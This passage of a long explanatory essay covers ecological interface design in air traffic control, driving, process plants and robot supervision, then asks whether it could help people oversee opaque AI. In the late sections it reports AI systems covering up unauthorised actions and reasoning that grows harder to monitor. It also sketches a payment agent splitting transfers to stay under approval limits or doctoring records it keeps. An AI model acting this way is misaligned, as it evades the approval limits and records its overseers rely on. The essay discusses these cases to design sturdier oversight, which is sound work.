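The study compared the display with no display, so a simple numeric readout of the gap might have provided some of the same benefit. Seppelt and Lee argued that the icons in production cars showed only fixed settings and would not have helped. They also thought that 44 failures in 20 minutes might make the display look less useful than it is, because drivers neglect a system that rarely fails. But the frequent failures might instead make it look more useful than it is, because nobody had told the drivers what the dashed lines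 meant and the failures gave them many chances to find out.

Some of the automation's limits are harder to show on a display. In a study for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, only two participants knew that the cruise control in their own car did not detect stopped vehicles. A shape based on the radar's measurements might show nothing as such a car approached a stationary queue. A display would have to show which vehicles the system has detected, so that the driver can compare them with those on the road. *Detection of new in-path targets by drivers* describes such a display, similar to a radar screen, for stop-and-go traffic. Its designers expected drivers to notice newly detected vehicles better with it than with icons, which do not show position.

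### How the solution space diagram works

Unlike drivers, who can check a display by looking at the road, air traffic controllers see aircraft only as symbols on a radar screen. Future systems may also recommend how to keep the aircraft apart. Researchers at Delft developed the solution space diagram from their traffic display for pilots. Controllers can open the diagram for any aircraft under their control.

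The diagram uses the same wedges as the pilots' display, one for each neighbouring aircraft, and a protected zone with a radius of five nautical miles. Two circles around the selected aircraft mark its lowest and highest speeds. Each point between the circles represents a velocity the aircraft could fly. The point's direction from the centre gives the heading, and its distance from the centre gives the speed. The area between the circles that no wedge covers is the solution space, where every combination of heading and speed avoids a conflict.

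A trained person can also use the diagram to infer where another aircraft is and how it is moving. The wedge points roughly towards the aircraft that causes it, and it is wider when that aircraft is closer. An aircraft 20 nautical miles away produces a wedge of about 29 degrees, and one 40 nautical miles away produces a wedge of about 14 degrees. The position of the wedge's tip gives the aircraft's speed and direction.

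This backwards reading matters because the data come from two sources. Radar places the aircraft on the screen, but the diagram uses data that each aircraft broadcasts about itself. Field studies have found that the radar and broadcast positions can differ by up to 7.5 nautical miles, often because the broadcast lags behind the aircraft.

Suppose an aircraft 20 miles away is crossing from left to right and its broadcast position is 7.5 miles behind its true position. Its wedge then points about 21 degrees too far to the left, so some headings to the right of the wedge look free but lead to a conflict. Automation that uses the same data may recommend one of them. The only clue is that the wedge does not line up with the aircraft on the radar screen, and this mismatch is smaller for more distant aircraft.

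### Checking advice based on faulty data

The Delft researchers tested whether people could spot such errors more easily if the display showed explicitly which aircraft caused each wedge. Clicking on a wedge highlighted the aircraft responsible, and pointing at an aircraft highlighted its wedge. These are means-ends links because they connect a limit on safe movement to the object that imposes it.

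Sixteen students and staff took part, all familiar with the diagram but none professional air traffic controllers. Half had the highlighting. They all supervised about 11 aircraft in a simulation running at three times normal speed. The automation occasionally recommended a manoeuvre and carried it out after 30 seconds unless the participant rejected it. Each participant received 16 recommendations in the four measured scenarios. In two of the scenarios, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 miles behind its true one, which made three of the four recommendations wrong.

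| Measure | Effect of the highlighting |
|---|---|
| Identifying the faulty aircraft and the type of error | Better in complex traffic; no significant difference in simple traffic |
| Rejecting wrong advice | No significant difference |
| Accepting correct advice | No significant difference |
| Time to respond | Slower in simple traffic with a fault; otherwise no significant difference |
| Workload | No significant difference |

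The highlighting therefore helped participants find the fault, at least in complex traffic, but did not reliably help them reject the wrong advice that resulted from it. Both groups accepted much of that advice. Only three of the sixteen participants rejected all or nearly all of it, two with the highlighting and one without, and two rejected none.

The experiment's rules partly explain this. Participants could not steer an aircraft until the automation had made a recommendation for it. Ten of the sixteen treated the recommendation mainly as a way to gain control. They pressed "accept" whatever they thought of the advice, then steered the aircraft their own way. Others noticed an error but mistook it for mere inefficiency, so they accepted the advice and tried to improve on it afterwards.

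Acceptance was thus a poor measure of belief. Participants' ratings of their agreement with each recommendation are a more direct measure, though they varied widely. Both groups agreed less when there was a fault. In simple traffic, the group with the highlighting gave lower ratings than the other group whether or not there was a fault, which looks more like general scepticism than an ability to tell good advice from bad.

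To measure that ability, an experiment has to count correct acceptances and correct rejections separately. Ten of the 16 recommendations here were correct, so a participant who accepted them all without checking would have been right 63 per cent of the time.

Everyone had the solution space diagram, so the experiment did not test the diagram itself. Earlier studies found that it reduced air traffic controllers' workload, particularly in dense traffic, but those results do not show that it helps people catch bad advice. With eight people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect on rejection.

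An ecological display that shows every safe option lets people judge an automated recommendation, but it also shows them alternatives they may prefer. In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin (2017) notes that operators may struggle with automation both because its reasoning is hidden and because that reasoning differs from their own. Showing the limits of the domain helps with the hidden reasoning but may make the difference more obvious.

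One remedy is to match the automation's advice to each person's usual way of solving conflicts. People would probably accept more of the advice, but they might also check it less carefully, because a wrong recommendation would look like one they would have made themselves.

The cruise control display did better on this point, since its users responded more to failures without giving up the system in normal use. This is probably because, in traffic, the display had accurate data about a limit that the automation had exceeded. In the Delft experiment and in the rain, the display relied on the same faulty data as the automation, so people had to notice that the display itself was wrong.

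### Warnings on the windscreen

Most ecological displays for driving help drivers who steer for themselves. Ma, Li and Zuo (2024) review several in *Design and Evaluation of Ecological Interface of Driving Warning System*. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues found that an ecological driver assistance display made drivers' judgements more accurate and more confident, and that drivers understood it faster at a glance than a conventional display. Schewe and colleagues designed ecological speedometers. Drivers controlled their speed more accurately with a flat version and kept to their lane better with a three-dimensional one.

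Ma and colleagues' display projects a coloured "carpet" onto the driver's view of the road. A green area shows where the car can safely go. A yellow or red area shows how far the current speed or steering exceeds the safe range, and this area shrinks as the driver corrects the error. In a simulator, they compared the display with warnings typical of current products. Twenty-two drivers aged 22 to 27 provided usable data, and each faced five dangerous situations with both displays.

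| Situation | Rated workload with the ecological display |
|---|---|
| Car ahead slows down | No significant difference |
| Speed limit drops | Lower |
| Car approaches from the side | Lower |
| Driver drifts out of the lane | No significant difference |
| Driver drifts while another car approaches | Lower, by about half |

The ecological design showed its clearest benefit in the last situation, where it combined two warnings that the conventional design presented separately. On average, drivers also looked at the ecological warning 63 per cent sooner and decided what to do 35 per cent sooner.

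The first of these gains may come more from the ecological warning's position than from its content. It always appeared near the centre of the driver's view, while at least one conventional warning appeared lower down. Decision time was measured until drivers pressed a button to indicate that they knew what to do, so it does not show whether they were right. Some experienced drivers said that the carpet took too much of their attention and that they preferred to judge for themselves when to slow down or turn.

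The display also shows drivers which way to correct, so it combines advice with a picture of the limits. That may be sensible when a collision is seconds away. But people did the driving throughout the experiment, so it provides little evidence about whether such a display would help them supervise a car that drives itself.

### One person and nine robots

A supervisor of several robots or drones cannot monitor every detail of each one. Butters, Jonasson and Pawar (2021), in *Exploring Effects of Information Filtering With a VR Interface for Multi-Robot Supervision*, studied this problem with fusion reactor maintenance in mind. Twenty-six people, some of them expert robot operators, used a virtual reality headset to direct nine simulated robots. Some robots explored the site, some inspected objects, and others recharged or repaired other robots.

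Butters and colleagues studied an interface that arranged information in layers, from a single robot's battery to the planned paths of several robots and the state of the whole site. They compared ways of hiding some of this information. Filtering by type made no significant difference compared with showing everything. Participants disliked filtering by distance, which hid details of distant robots.

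This was not an ecological display, and its layers went from parts to wholes instead of from equipment to purposes. Butters and colleagues also concluded that the task was too easy to overwhelm anyone, so filtering could improve little. Still, constraints can explain the dislike of filtering by distance. Suppose a robot has enough charge to travel 400 m and is 380 m from the nearest charging robot. It needs attention now, however far it is from the supervisor's viewpoint. A work domain analysis would lead a designer to show the margin between each robot's range and its distance from the nearest charging robot, and to make the robots with the smallest margins most prominent.

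Some evidence supports showing robots' surroundings in this way. Butters and colleagues cite Sawaragi and others, who applied ecological interface design to the remote control of a robot. Sawaragi's interface used a shared three-dimensional view of the obstacles around the robot, which let the operator and the robot's automation work together at the level of practised skill. Butters and colleagues also cite an experiment with no more than three robots, in which virtual reality improved operators' awareness without adding to their workload. In the same experiment, predictions of what the robots would do next had no significant effect.

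A supervisor of nine robots also has to divide attention among them. The cruise control display worked for a driver who had one gap to watch and could check it through the windscreen. Nine such displays side by side would recreate the problem of the conventional control room.

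## Faulty sensors, cost and the evidence across fields

An ecological graphic combines several readings, so one broken sensor can distort the whole shape, whereas on a conventional panel it affects only one indicator. Ecological displays also tend to need more sensors. The P display for DURESS showed no flows, while the mass balance on the P+F display needed readings of the water entering and leaving each reservoir. Vicente and Rasmussen recognised in 1992 that operators might go on trusting an ecological display when its data were wrong.

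### One wrong flow meter

Suppose a reservoir holds 100 kg of water, with 0.5 kg flowing in and 0.5 kg flowing out each second. The inflow meter then starts to read 0.1 kg a second too low. On the display, the top of the funnel, which shows inflow, narrows and the side leans. The reservoir appears to be losing 6 kg a minute, though the actual flows haven't changed. An operator who trusts the display will open the inflow valve until the side is vertical again. Inflow is then 0.6 kg a second, so the reservoir gains 6 kg a minute while the display shows equal flows.

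The energy graphic uses the same meter to calculate how much heat the feedwater brings in. That figure falls from 21 kW to 16.8 kW when the fault appears, so the reservoir seems to be losing energy as well. Both graphics depend on the same faulty meter, so their agreement does not confirm the loss, though it may appear to.

The volume scale has its own sensor, and its reading does not change while the funnel indicates a loss. This contradiction is the operator's clue, but its meaning is not always obvious. The table compares two faults that look identical on the mass graphic. In both, the side of the funnel is vertical, as if the volume were steady, but the volume falls.

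| | Leak of 0.1 kg a second | Inflow meter reads 0.1 kg a second too high |
|---|---|---|
| Inflow on the display | 0.5 kg/s | 0.5 kg/s |
| Actual inflow | 0.5 kg/s | 0.4 kg/s |
| Outflow through the valve | 0.5 kg/s | 0.5 kg/s |
| Volume after 100 seconds | 90 litres | 90 litres |
| Temperature after 100 seconds | 40 °C | 42.6 °C |

The temperature distinguishes the two faults. A leak leaves the remaining water at 40 °C. With the faulty meter, less cold water is entering than the display shows, so the heater warms the water above 40 °C. A display with both balances therefore contains enough information to tell a leak from a faulty meter, but the operator has to reason it through, leave the controls alone in the meantime and have a working thermometer.

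A program can check for such contradictions continuously. It subtracts the change in volume that the flow meters predict from the change that the level sensor measures:

r = dV/dt − (I − O) / ρ

The remainder r should be close to zero. In both columns of the table it is −0.1 litres a second, so the program would raise an alarm for either fault. Some control engineers would automate the whole diagnosis because people overlook faulty sensors. Supporters of ecological displays reply that a diagnostic model covers only the faults its designers foresaw. The two approaches complement each other quite well because a program will detect a small remainder sooner than a person, while the operator may know that a technician serviced the meter that morning.

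### The pasteurizer experiments

Dal Vernon Reising and Penelope Sanderson studied the problem with a simulated pasteurization plant, which heats a liquid to kill bacteria. *Work Domain Analysis of a Pasteurization Plant* used abstraction hierarchies to examine how unreliable or faulty sensors affect what an operator can understand. In *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators*, Reising (1999) then extended the hierarchy to show which instruments a display requires. Reising also designed an ecological interface for the plant and compared it with a mimic display that showed the measured values as numbers.

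The experiments varied whether dedicated sensors supplied the data for the graphics or the computer derived them from measurements taken elsewhere in the plant. Derived values can hide a fault. Suppose a pump sends 0.8 kg of water a second into two branches through equally open valves, and the only flow meter is at the pump. The computer can assume an even split and show 0.4 kg a second in each branch. If something blocks one branch and the pump keeps up its flow, all the water goes down the other, but the display still shows an even split.

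Reising and Sanderson reported that people diagnosed failures best with the ecological display and a full set of instruments. With a minimal set, performance fell much further on the ecological display than on the mimic display, and was slightly worse on the ecological display, though not significantly.

In the thesis, sensor failures did not harm steady control of the plant with either display. Even with distant measurements, the ecological interface helped people detect failures and reason about them in general terms, but their diagnoses were less accurate. Perhaps the graphics drew attention to a problem but indicated the wrong location. Neither interface was better on average for diagnosis or control, but that average includes the conditions in which the ecological display did badly, so it is compatible with the display's success under good conditions.

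The result means that designers have to count instruments in the cost of the display. Reising warned that current sensor technology and plants' policies for choosing instruments could be obstacles. An older plant that adopts the graphics without adding sensors may benefit little from the new display. The result also affects how far other experiments apply outside the laboratory, because a simulator can supply an exact value for any variable, including some that no real plant or hospital measures.

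### Noise is a milder problem than a wrong reading

Even a working sensor is noisy, meaning that its readings vary randomly around the correct value. Noise affects a balance more than a single reading. Suppose two flow meters each read about 0.5 kg a second, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 0.02 kg a second, or 4 per cent of the flow. The noise in the difference between them is

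√(0.02² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.028 kg a second

If the reservoir is really gaining 0.04 kg a second, the noise is 70 per cent of the quantity the funnel is supposed to show, so the funnel's side will visibly shake.

In *Effects of Data Uncertainty in a Process Control Microworld*, St-Cyr and Vicente (2003) predicted before running their experiments that noise would make users of both DURESS displays perform worse and control the plant less steadily. They expected P+F users to do no worse than P users. In *Sensor Noise and Ecological Interface Design*, St-Cyr (2006) used a single-sensor-single-indicator display for the comparison.

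The published results were better than predicted. In *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013) gradually increased the noise in selected sensors of DURESS III, a later version of the plant. At every noise level, people with the ecological display reached their targets significantly faster. They also had fewer and shorter swings around the targets.

This is good evidence that noise need not spoil an ecological display, but it doesn't settle how faulty sensors affect one. An operator can average a fluctuating line by eye because noise moves it both ways, whereas a faulty meter shifts it in one direction for as long as the fault lasts. The experiment also tested control, which Reising had found unaffected even by sensor failures. The problems in the pasteurizer experiments were with diagnosis.

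Other experiments suggest that the best display for detecting a fault is not always the best for explaining it. In a study published in 2000, Burns compared displays of a simulated coal-fired power station with 402 variables. People detected faults fastest with a display that did little to integrate the data, but diagnosed them fastest and most accurately with the most integrated one. An odd reading may stand out more on its own, but seeing how it relates to other readings helps people explain it. The Delft air traffic experiment showed that acting on the explanation is a separate problem.

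Operators are most likely to recognize a sensor fault from a distorted shape when the screen also shows an independent measurement of the same thing and they have time to compare the two. The shape is most likely to mislead them when they act on it alone, or when the computer has used the faulty reading to calculate every value that might contradict it.

### Three reviews

In his 2002 review, *Ecological Interface Design: Progress and Challenges*, Vicente concluded that ecological displays improved problem-solving performance compared with industry's usual designs, but noted that nobody had yet tested one with professional operators in a full-scale simulator. The tests at Halden and in the petrochemical industry later filled part of that gap.

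McIlroy and Stanton (2015), in *Ecological Interface Design Two Decades On*, examined how designers had applied the method since Vicente and Rasmussen's 1992 paper. They found that 40 per cent of the applications they reviewed did not cite the distinction between skills, rules and knowledge, although the method's three design principles come from it. Applications also differed in how they used the abstraction hierarchy and in which later phases of cognitive work analysis they added.

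Designers who do not cite the idea may still have applied it, since they could have learned the principles from a textbook. But the missing citation makes the published successes harder to interpret. If a display used only the hierarchy, its success supports the method's way of choosing content but provides little evidence about its principles for choosing form. McIlroy and Stanton see the variation partly as a sign of flexibility, and ask designers to report clearly what they used and what they changed.

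Bennett and Flach's 2019 review found strong results where physical laws govern the work, but few studies of nonvisual displays. Sanderson and Watson (2005), in *From information content to auditory display with ecological interface design*, had argued that attempts to use other senses exposed hidden assumptions in the method. They proposed extra steps for turning the analysis into sound, because the original method assumes a visual display.

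Bennett and Flach's review was targeted rather than exhaustive, so it may omit unsuccessful displays. Both reviewers, like Vicente, helped develop the method. None of the three reviews is a meta-analysis, which would combine effect sizes across studies. Combining them would be difficult because the measures differ. One study measured minutes to reach a target temperature, another counted correct items in a battlefield report, and in a third, experts awarded points.

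### Weaknesses that recur

Many of the experiments had about eight people in each group. A study of that size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large. If the real benefit of a display is half a standard deviation, the study will find a significant difference only about 15 per cent of the time. When it does, the measured difference has to be at least 1.07 standard deviations, more than twice the real one. If journals mostly publish significant results, the literature will exaggerate the benefit even when every experiment is conducted honestly. Having everyone use both displays makes a study more sensitive, but practice with one display can then affect performance with the other.

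In most of the studies, the people who designed the display also tested it. They know which faults it shows well, and it is natural to choose scenarios that include those faults. They have usually spent months improving their own display and much less time on the comparison display. The early medical study and the RAPTOR experiment both used laboratory stand-ins for real equipment. The ecological displays at Halden were compared with stronger alternatives, and their benefit was narrower.

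The most persistent problem is extra information in the ecological display, because later studies in other fields often repeated the imbalance between the P and P+F displays. An ecological display that gets additional sensors may also owe its success to them. *Benefits of Ecological Interfaces Under Equivalent Sensor Sets* (Jamieson, Ma and St-Cyr, 2020) addresses the comparison with equal sensors. A plant manager deciding how to spend a fixed budget would also want a comparison between an ecological display and a conventional one with the same new sensors.

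Some of the weaknesses put ecological displays at a disadvantage. Participants often had a few hours of training or less, and professionals were comparing an unfamiliar display with one they had used for years. Analysts can also miss benefits in their own data. In *Revisiting three ecological interface design experiments to investigate performance and control stability*, Carrasco, Jamieson and St-Cyr (2014) reanalysed the learning phase of two DURESS experiments whose groups were balanced by cognitive style. They found that people with the ecological display had reached their targets faster and controlled the plant more steadily in normal operation, where earlier reports had found no difference. The comparison with a third experiment, which involved early faults and sensor noise, supported the same conclusion.

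Balancing the groups matters because holist thinkers had gained most from the P+F display, so an uneven split could have created a false advantage. Carrasco and colleagues chose their measures for existing data, however, and two of the three researchers had worked on the noise experiment. A new experiment with the measures fixed in advance would be more convincing.

The literature lacks field trials most of all. Unanticipated events are too rare to rely on in a trial, but researchers could measure how soon operators respond to ordinary disturbances and how often they return to the old screens. A trial would also test the display with real sensors, including their drift, gaps and maintenance errors.

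### Why few workplaces have adopted the method

The analysis takes a lot of work before anyone draws a graphic. *Work Domain Analysis of a Pasteurization Plant* describes building a thorough abstraction hierarchy for a complex system as a large task, with very few detailed published examples to learn from. At Halden, one subsystem took an analyst about three months. The result is also uncertain, which makes the work hard to budget for. In *Perspicacity*, Flach describes the method as exploring a work domain "in the hope of discovering" useful representations.

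The benefits are also hard to price. Suppose a plant has one unanticipated event every 20 years, each costing 10 million euros, and a new display would prevent the loss in one of every ten such events. The display would be worth about 50,000 euros a year, but nobody can check any of the three figures. Faster and steadier control on ordinary days would be much easier to sell, so the reanalysis of the DURESS data has some commercial relevance.

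Regulated industries have further reasons for caution. A regulator has to consider how a graphic behaves when its data are wrong, and a shape that depends on six sensors can go wrong in more ways than a gauge. Experience in service would reassure the regulator, but a plant can't gain it until the regulator approves the display.

Aviation instruments follow common standards, and pilots' training certificates depend on them. Van Paassen and colleagues conclude that designers must at first keep the existing displays and add new ones in a format that matches the current instruments and the view outside. This gives pilots more to look at, but it keeps the old instruments available for those who prefer them. Most of these new displays support only one time span, such as the next few seconds or the rest of the flight. Nobody has yet designed an integrated interface that covers several, so a cockpit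 might need more than one new display.

Van Paassen and colleagues also consider the method suited to revolutionary designs, because it starts from the work domain instead of from current users and tasks. This helps when the current display leaves out something important, but it is a disadvantage in an industry that changes its equipment a piece at a time and has thousands of people trained on the old version.

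Advocates have answers to some of these objections. They reply that operators of dangerous systems need extensive training whichever display they use. Bennett and Flach point out that the method relies on mature interface technology, so designers need not wait for new hardware. Designers can also use Reising's extension of the hierarchy to identify missing sensors during plant design, when adding them is cheaper.

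Borst and colleagues care more about engineers adopting the method's general lessons than its label. On that view, counting only the displays with that label underestimates the method's influence. But good engineers may also reach similar designs without the effort of a full work domain analysis.

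## Whether the method can help people oversee opaque AI

An engineer can read a cruise control's program to find the rules it follows. Nobody writes such rules for a large neural network. Instead, training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs score well. Developers can look up every weight and may still be unable to explain a particular answer.

Ecological interface design might help in two ways. A designer could model the domain the AI acts on, so that a supervisor can check the AI's actions without knowing its reasoning, or could model the AI itself, including its purposes, laws, functions and parts. Neither approach has much direct evidence, so much of the argument has to be inferred from how the method works elsewhere.

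### An agent that pays the bills

The following example is an illustration, not a tested system. A firm uses an AI agent, a language model that can operate software, to pay its suppliers. A work domain analysis would describe the firm's money and leave out the agent. The purpose is to pay what the firm owes, on time, without running out of cash. At the level of abstract function,

closing cash = opening cash + receipts − payments

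In the same way, the amount owed to each supplier rises with each accepted invoice and falls with each payment. This level also includes the departments' budgets, which are limits people have chosen. The next level down covers ordering, approving and paying. Below that are the bank accounts and the limits on what each person may authorise, and the lowest level contains the individual orders and invoices.

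Suppose the firm starts the day with €80,000, receives €15,000, and the agent reports payments of €22,000, so the account should hold €73,000. If the bank reports €69,000, €4,000 has left the account without appearing in the agent's report. A supervisor can see this without reading the agent's reasoning. The table shows four other cases.

| What the agent does | What the display shows |
|---|---|
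| Pays a €6,000 invoice twice | The amount owed to the supplier falls to −€6,000 |
| Splits a €12,000 payment in two to stay under a €10,000 approval limit | Two payments linked to one order that nobody approved |
| Pays a €5,000 bill for a department with €3,000 left | Spending passes the budget line |
| Pays a forged €4,800 invoice that matches a real order | Nothing unusual |

In the last case, the forger has copied a supplier's invoice and changed only the bank details. The order is genuine and the amount is right, so cash and the amount owed both fall by €4,800, just as they would if the supplier had been paid. The cash balance will reveal a missing sum whatever the cause, but it won't reveal that a payment went to the wrong person if the paperwork looks right. The firm finds out when the supplier asks for its money. A designer could add a comparison with the bank details on file, but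 would have to think of this kind of fraud first.

The check also depends on where the data come from. The bank's figure is useful because the agent cannot change it. If the agent also keeps the list of approved suppliers and records the deliveries, it could make a bad payment look regular. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that AI systems, including Anthropic's Claude, have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. In DURESS, by contrast, a stuck valve could not falsify the flow meter's reading. To supervise an agent, a designer therefore has to take the important readings from sources the agent cannot write to.

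The main argument for a domain model is that it doesn't rely on the AI's account of itself. Language models often write out their reasoning, and developers monitor it for signs of trouble. Lindsey reports that this monitoring may be getting less reliable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Neither change affects the quantities in a domain model, such as the firm's cash balance, and the model also remains valid when the firm replaces one AI with another.

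Financial accounts suit this approach unusually well because people have spent centuries making money easy to track. Software may suit it too, since a computer can work out which parts of a program depend on which others. *Ironies of Generative AI* recommends that coding assistants show how a suggestion affects code elsewhere in the program, but does not test the idea. It is harder to think of a balance that would reveal a misleading legal summary or bad medical advice.

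### Learned advice in air traffic control

An experiment in air traffic control comes fairly close to testing a domain model as a check on a learned system. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues had professional controllers respond to machine-learning advice, sometimes with a solution space diagram. The study was part of MAHALO, a European project that planned to develop an ecological interface for its learning system.

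Thirty-four controllers in Italy and Sweden took part, and 32 provided usable data. Each first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Some weeks later, they supervised an agent that handled routine traffic and recommended a change of heading whenever two aircraft were in conflict. The recommendation matched the controller's own habits or the group's, or came from a program that had learned to keep aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes. The display showed the new heading as a line, added the diagram to the line, or added both the diagram and a written explanation. Each controller did 18 runs, one for each combination of recommendation, display and traffic situation, of which there were two.

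Controllers' acceptance of the advice and their agreement with it depended on how closely it matched their preferences, and particularly on the distance it left between the aircraft. Westin and colleagues list no main effect of the diagram or the written explanation in their summary of the results.

The diagram may still be useful for checking an AI. The controllers had about 20 years' experience on average, and each run contained one conflict between two aircraft at the same height, so they could probably judge the advice from the radar screen alone. The researchers measured things such as acceptance, agreement, understanding, workload and response time, but not how often controllers caught unsafe advice. A display that helps people reject bad advice could lower acceptance.

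The experiment is also only a partial test of opaque AI, because only the group advice and the optimised advice came from trained models. The researchers had too little data to train an adequate network for each controller, so they built the personal advice from consistent patterns in each controller's solutions.

According to CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, a summary of the project for the European Commission, controllers were open to using the system but less keen to act on its output without inspecting it first. They evidently wanted some way to check the advice, though the experiment did not show that the diagram was the best way to do so.

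### What lenders need to know

Catherine Burns, who worked on the Halden displays, and Murat Dikmen tried a different use of work domain analysis. Explanations of AI decisions usually describe the model, for example by listing the facts about a borrower that most affected its prediction. Someone who knows little about lending may not know whether those facts should matter.

In *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Dikmen used work domain analysis to find knowledge that could be added to AI explanations. In an online credit-approval study with 100 participants, people's perceptions of the AI improved somewhat, though this depended on the context.

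In the next experiment, 60 people without financial expertise invested in simulated loans between individuals, with advice from an AI assistant. One group had knowledge about lending on a separate display, another had it built into the assistant, and a third did not have it. Participants with this knowledge relied less on the assistant when it was wrong.

The published accounts differ on whether they also invested better. Dikmen's thesis reports better task performance, but *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI* (Dikmen and Burns, 2022) reports that overall investing performance did not change. The two may refer to different measures. Until that is clear, it is safer to rely only on the finding both accounts share.

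People can get better at rejecting wrong advice without making better decisions overall. Suppose an assistant gives correct advice on 80 of 100 yes-or-no decisions. Someone who always follows it gets 80 right. Someone with more knowledge might reject 10 of the 20 wrong recommendations but also 10 of the 80 correct ones, and would still get 80 right. Participants with the added knowledge reported less trust in the assistant, so some of the effect may have come from general caution. The Delft experiment with faulty aircraft positions raised the same problem.

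The lending experiment supports the idea that people can use domain knowledge to resist a mistaken AI. It provides less support for ecological interface design itself. The knowledge came from expert decision makers, and a designer might have collected it by interviewing them, without building a hierarchy. As in the DURESS experiments, the groups also had different amounts of information. The participants were novices, whereas Vicente and Rasmussen designed for trained operators.

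### Oversight interfaces from outside the method

Other recent studies of how people oversee AI do not use ecological interface design or work domain analysis, but they help show where a domain model would be useful.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked four groups of three people, with backgrounds in psychology or computer science, to check an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many participants checked every test individually and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked for the AI's particular weaknesses or concentrated on borderline cases. The groups then designed paper prototypes, and the researchers derived twelve design considerations from the results and a theory of what makes work satisfying.

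A supervisor of the bill-paying agent could watch the balances instead of checking every payment. Grading offers fewer shortcuts like this because one student's mark generally doesn't limit another's. The exception is that equivalent answers should earn equal marks, so a display could put similar answers with different marks side by side. This would catch inconsistent grading but not a mistake the AI makes every time.

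Faas and colleagues also describe four conditions for effective oversight, taken from earlier work. The person needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions, and the motivation to do the job properly. An ecological display mainly provides the knowledge. If the bank sends each payment immediately, a supervisor who notices an error a minute later no longer has the power to stop the payment.

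*Interactive and inspectable LLM planning for human-in-the-loop EV battery disassembly* (Pedretti, Contreras and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that take apart electric car batteries. A language model plans the order in which to remove the parts, then checks the plan. For example, screws have to come out before the module they hold. Finally, an ordinary program deletes from the plan any part that does not match the list of objects the cameras detected. The operator can inspect the scene description given to the model and the plan at each stage.

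The system produced completely correct plans for 95.9 per cent of a set of 600 requests, up from 82.4 per cent with an earlier version. About half of the gain came from replacing the language model. The researchers had also used these requests while developing the system, so its performance on new ones may be lower. In a pilot with 12 people, participants took less time with the new interface than with the previous one to reach an answer they accepted. They also reported a lower workload, and all of them preferred the new interface.

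The final program resembles a very small domain model, since it enforces the rule that a robot can only remove a part that is there. It also has the familiar weakness of depending on sensors. If the cameras miss a screw, the program cannot add it, and the plan may have the robot pull out a module that is still attached.

The pilot measured how quickly people accepted an answer, so someone who quickly accepted a wrong plan would also have scored well. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes a more demanding standard that measures whether people detect problems, how well they intervene, how long it takes, how much mental effort it requires and how well the system recovers. By that standard, nobody can yet say whether an ecological display would improve oversight of an AI agent.

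### Supervising the AI or working with it

In *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023), Naikar and colleagues question whether people should be supervisors. They argue that people who only monitor machines and intervene when something fails will not cope well in settings such as military operations and wildfires, where conditions change constantly and an AI may meet situations unlike any in its training data. People and machines will also notice different things, so they should share tasks and pass them back and forth as circumstances change.

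The paper suggests cognitive work analysis as a framework for designing such arrangements, and lists Salmon and colleagues among the researchers who have already recognised the method's importance for AI. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment.

The forged invoice is an argument in their favour. A clerk who still deals with suppliers might know that this one has not changed its bank, while a supervisor watching balances would have no reason to ask. But accountants have good reason to separate the people who make payments from those who check them. A clerk who works with the agent all day may come to accept its habits. A firm could have one person work alongside the agent and another watch the accounts, although this would take some of the labour the agent was supposed to save.

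### A hierarchy for the AI itself

A domain model shows the supervisor a bad payment only once the agent proposes or makes it. A model of the agent might show that the agent is about to make a mistake. Suppose a designer tries to build one by using the five levels of the abstraction hierarchy to describe the bill-paying agent instead of the firm's money.

The agent's intended functional purpose is to pay what the firm owes. But training rewards outputs that score well, so the agent may have learned something slightly different. If nearly all the invoices in its training were genuine, paying anything that looks like an invoice would have scored almost as well as paying only real debts. The intended purpose is still the right standard for judging the agent, but it is a less reliable guide to what the agent will do.

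At the other end, physical form corresponds to the weights and the connections between them. The developer can see them all, but a firm that rents a closed model over the internet usually can't.

Physical function would describe what each component does, and researchers made some progress on this in late 2026. A neuron in a neural network is a unit that produces a number, its activation, from the numbers it receives. Many researchers had given up on interpreting neurons individually because a single neuron often seemed to respond to unrelated things. In October, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was mostly a misreading. Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately in the language model Qwen3-32B and estimated that about 90 per cent of these had one main job, another 7 per cent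 or so had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood.

On this account, a neuron that seems to mix concepts usually started by detecting one concept and then came to detect a neighbouring one as well. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

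*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron's triggers look unrelated, but it adds the name "John" both when the subject is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the writer of the Gospel of John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

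Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, likewise found that neurons can be described concisely and predicted, and also that only a small share matter at any moment. When they kept only the strongest 7.8 per cent of activations in one model, its prediction error rose by 2.9 per cent. But inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on error to 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest for each token (a word or piece of a word).

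### The missing middle

A display of accurately labeled neurons would resemble a conventional control room, with one indicator per component, but it would have far more indicators. An ecological display also needs to show the levels between the system's parts and its purpose.

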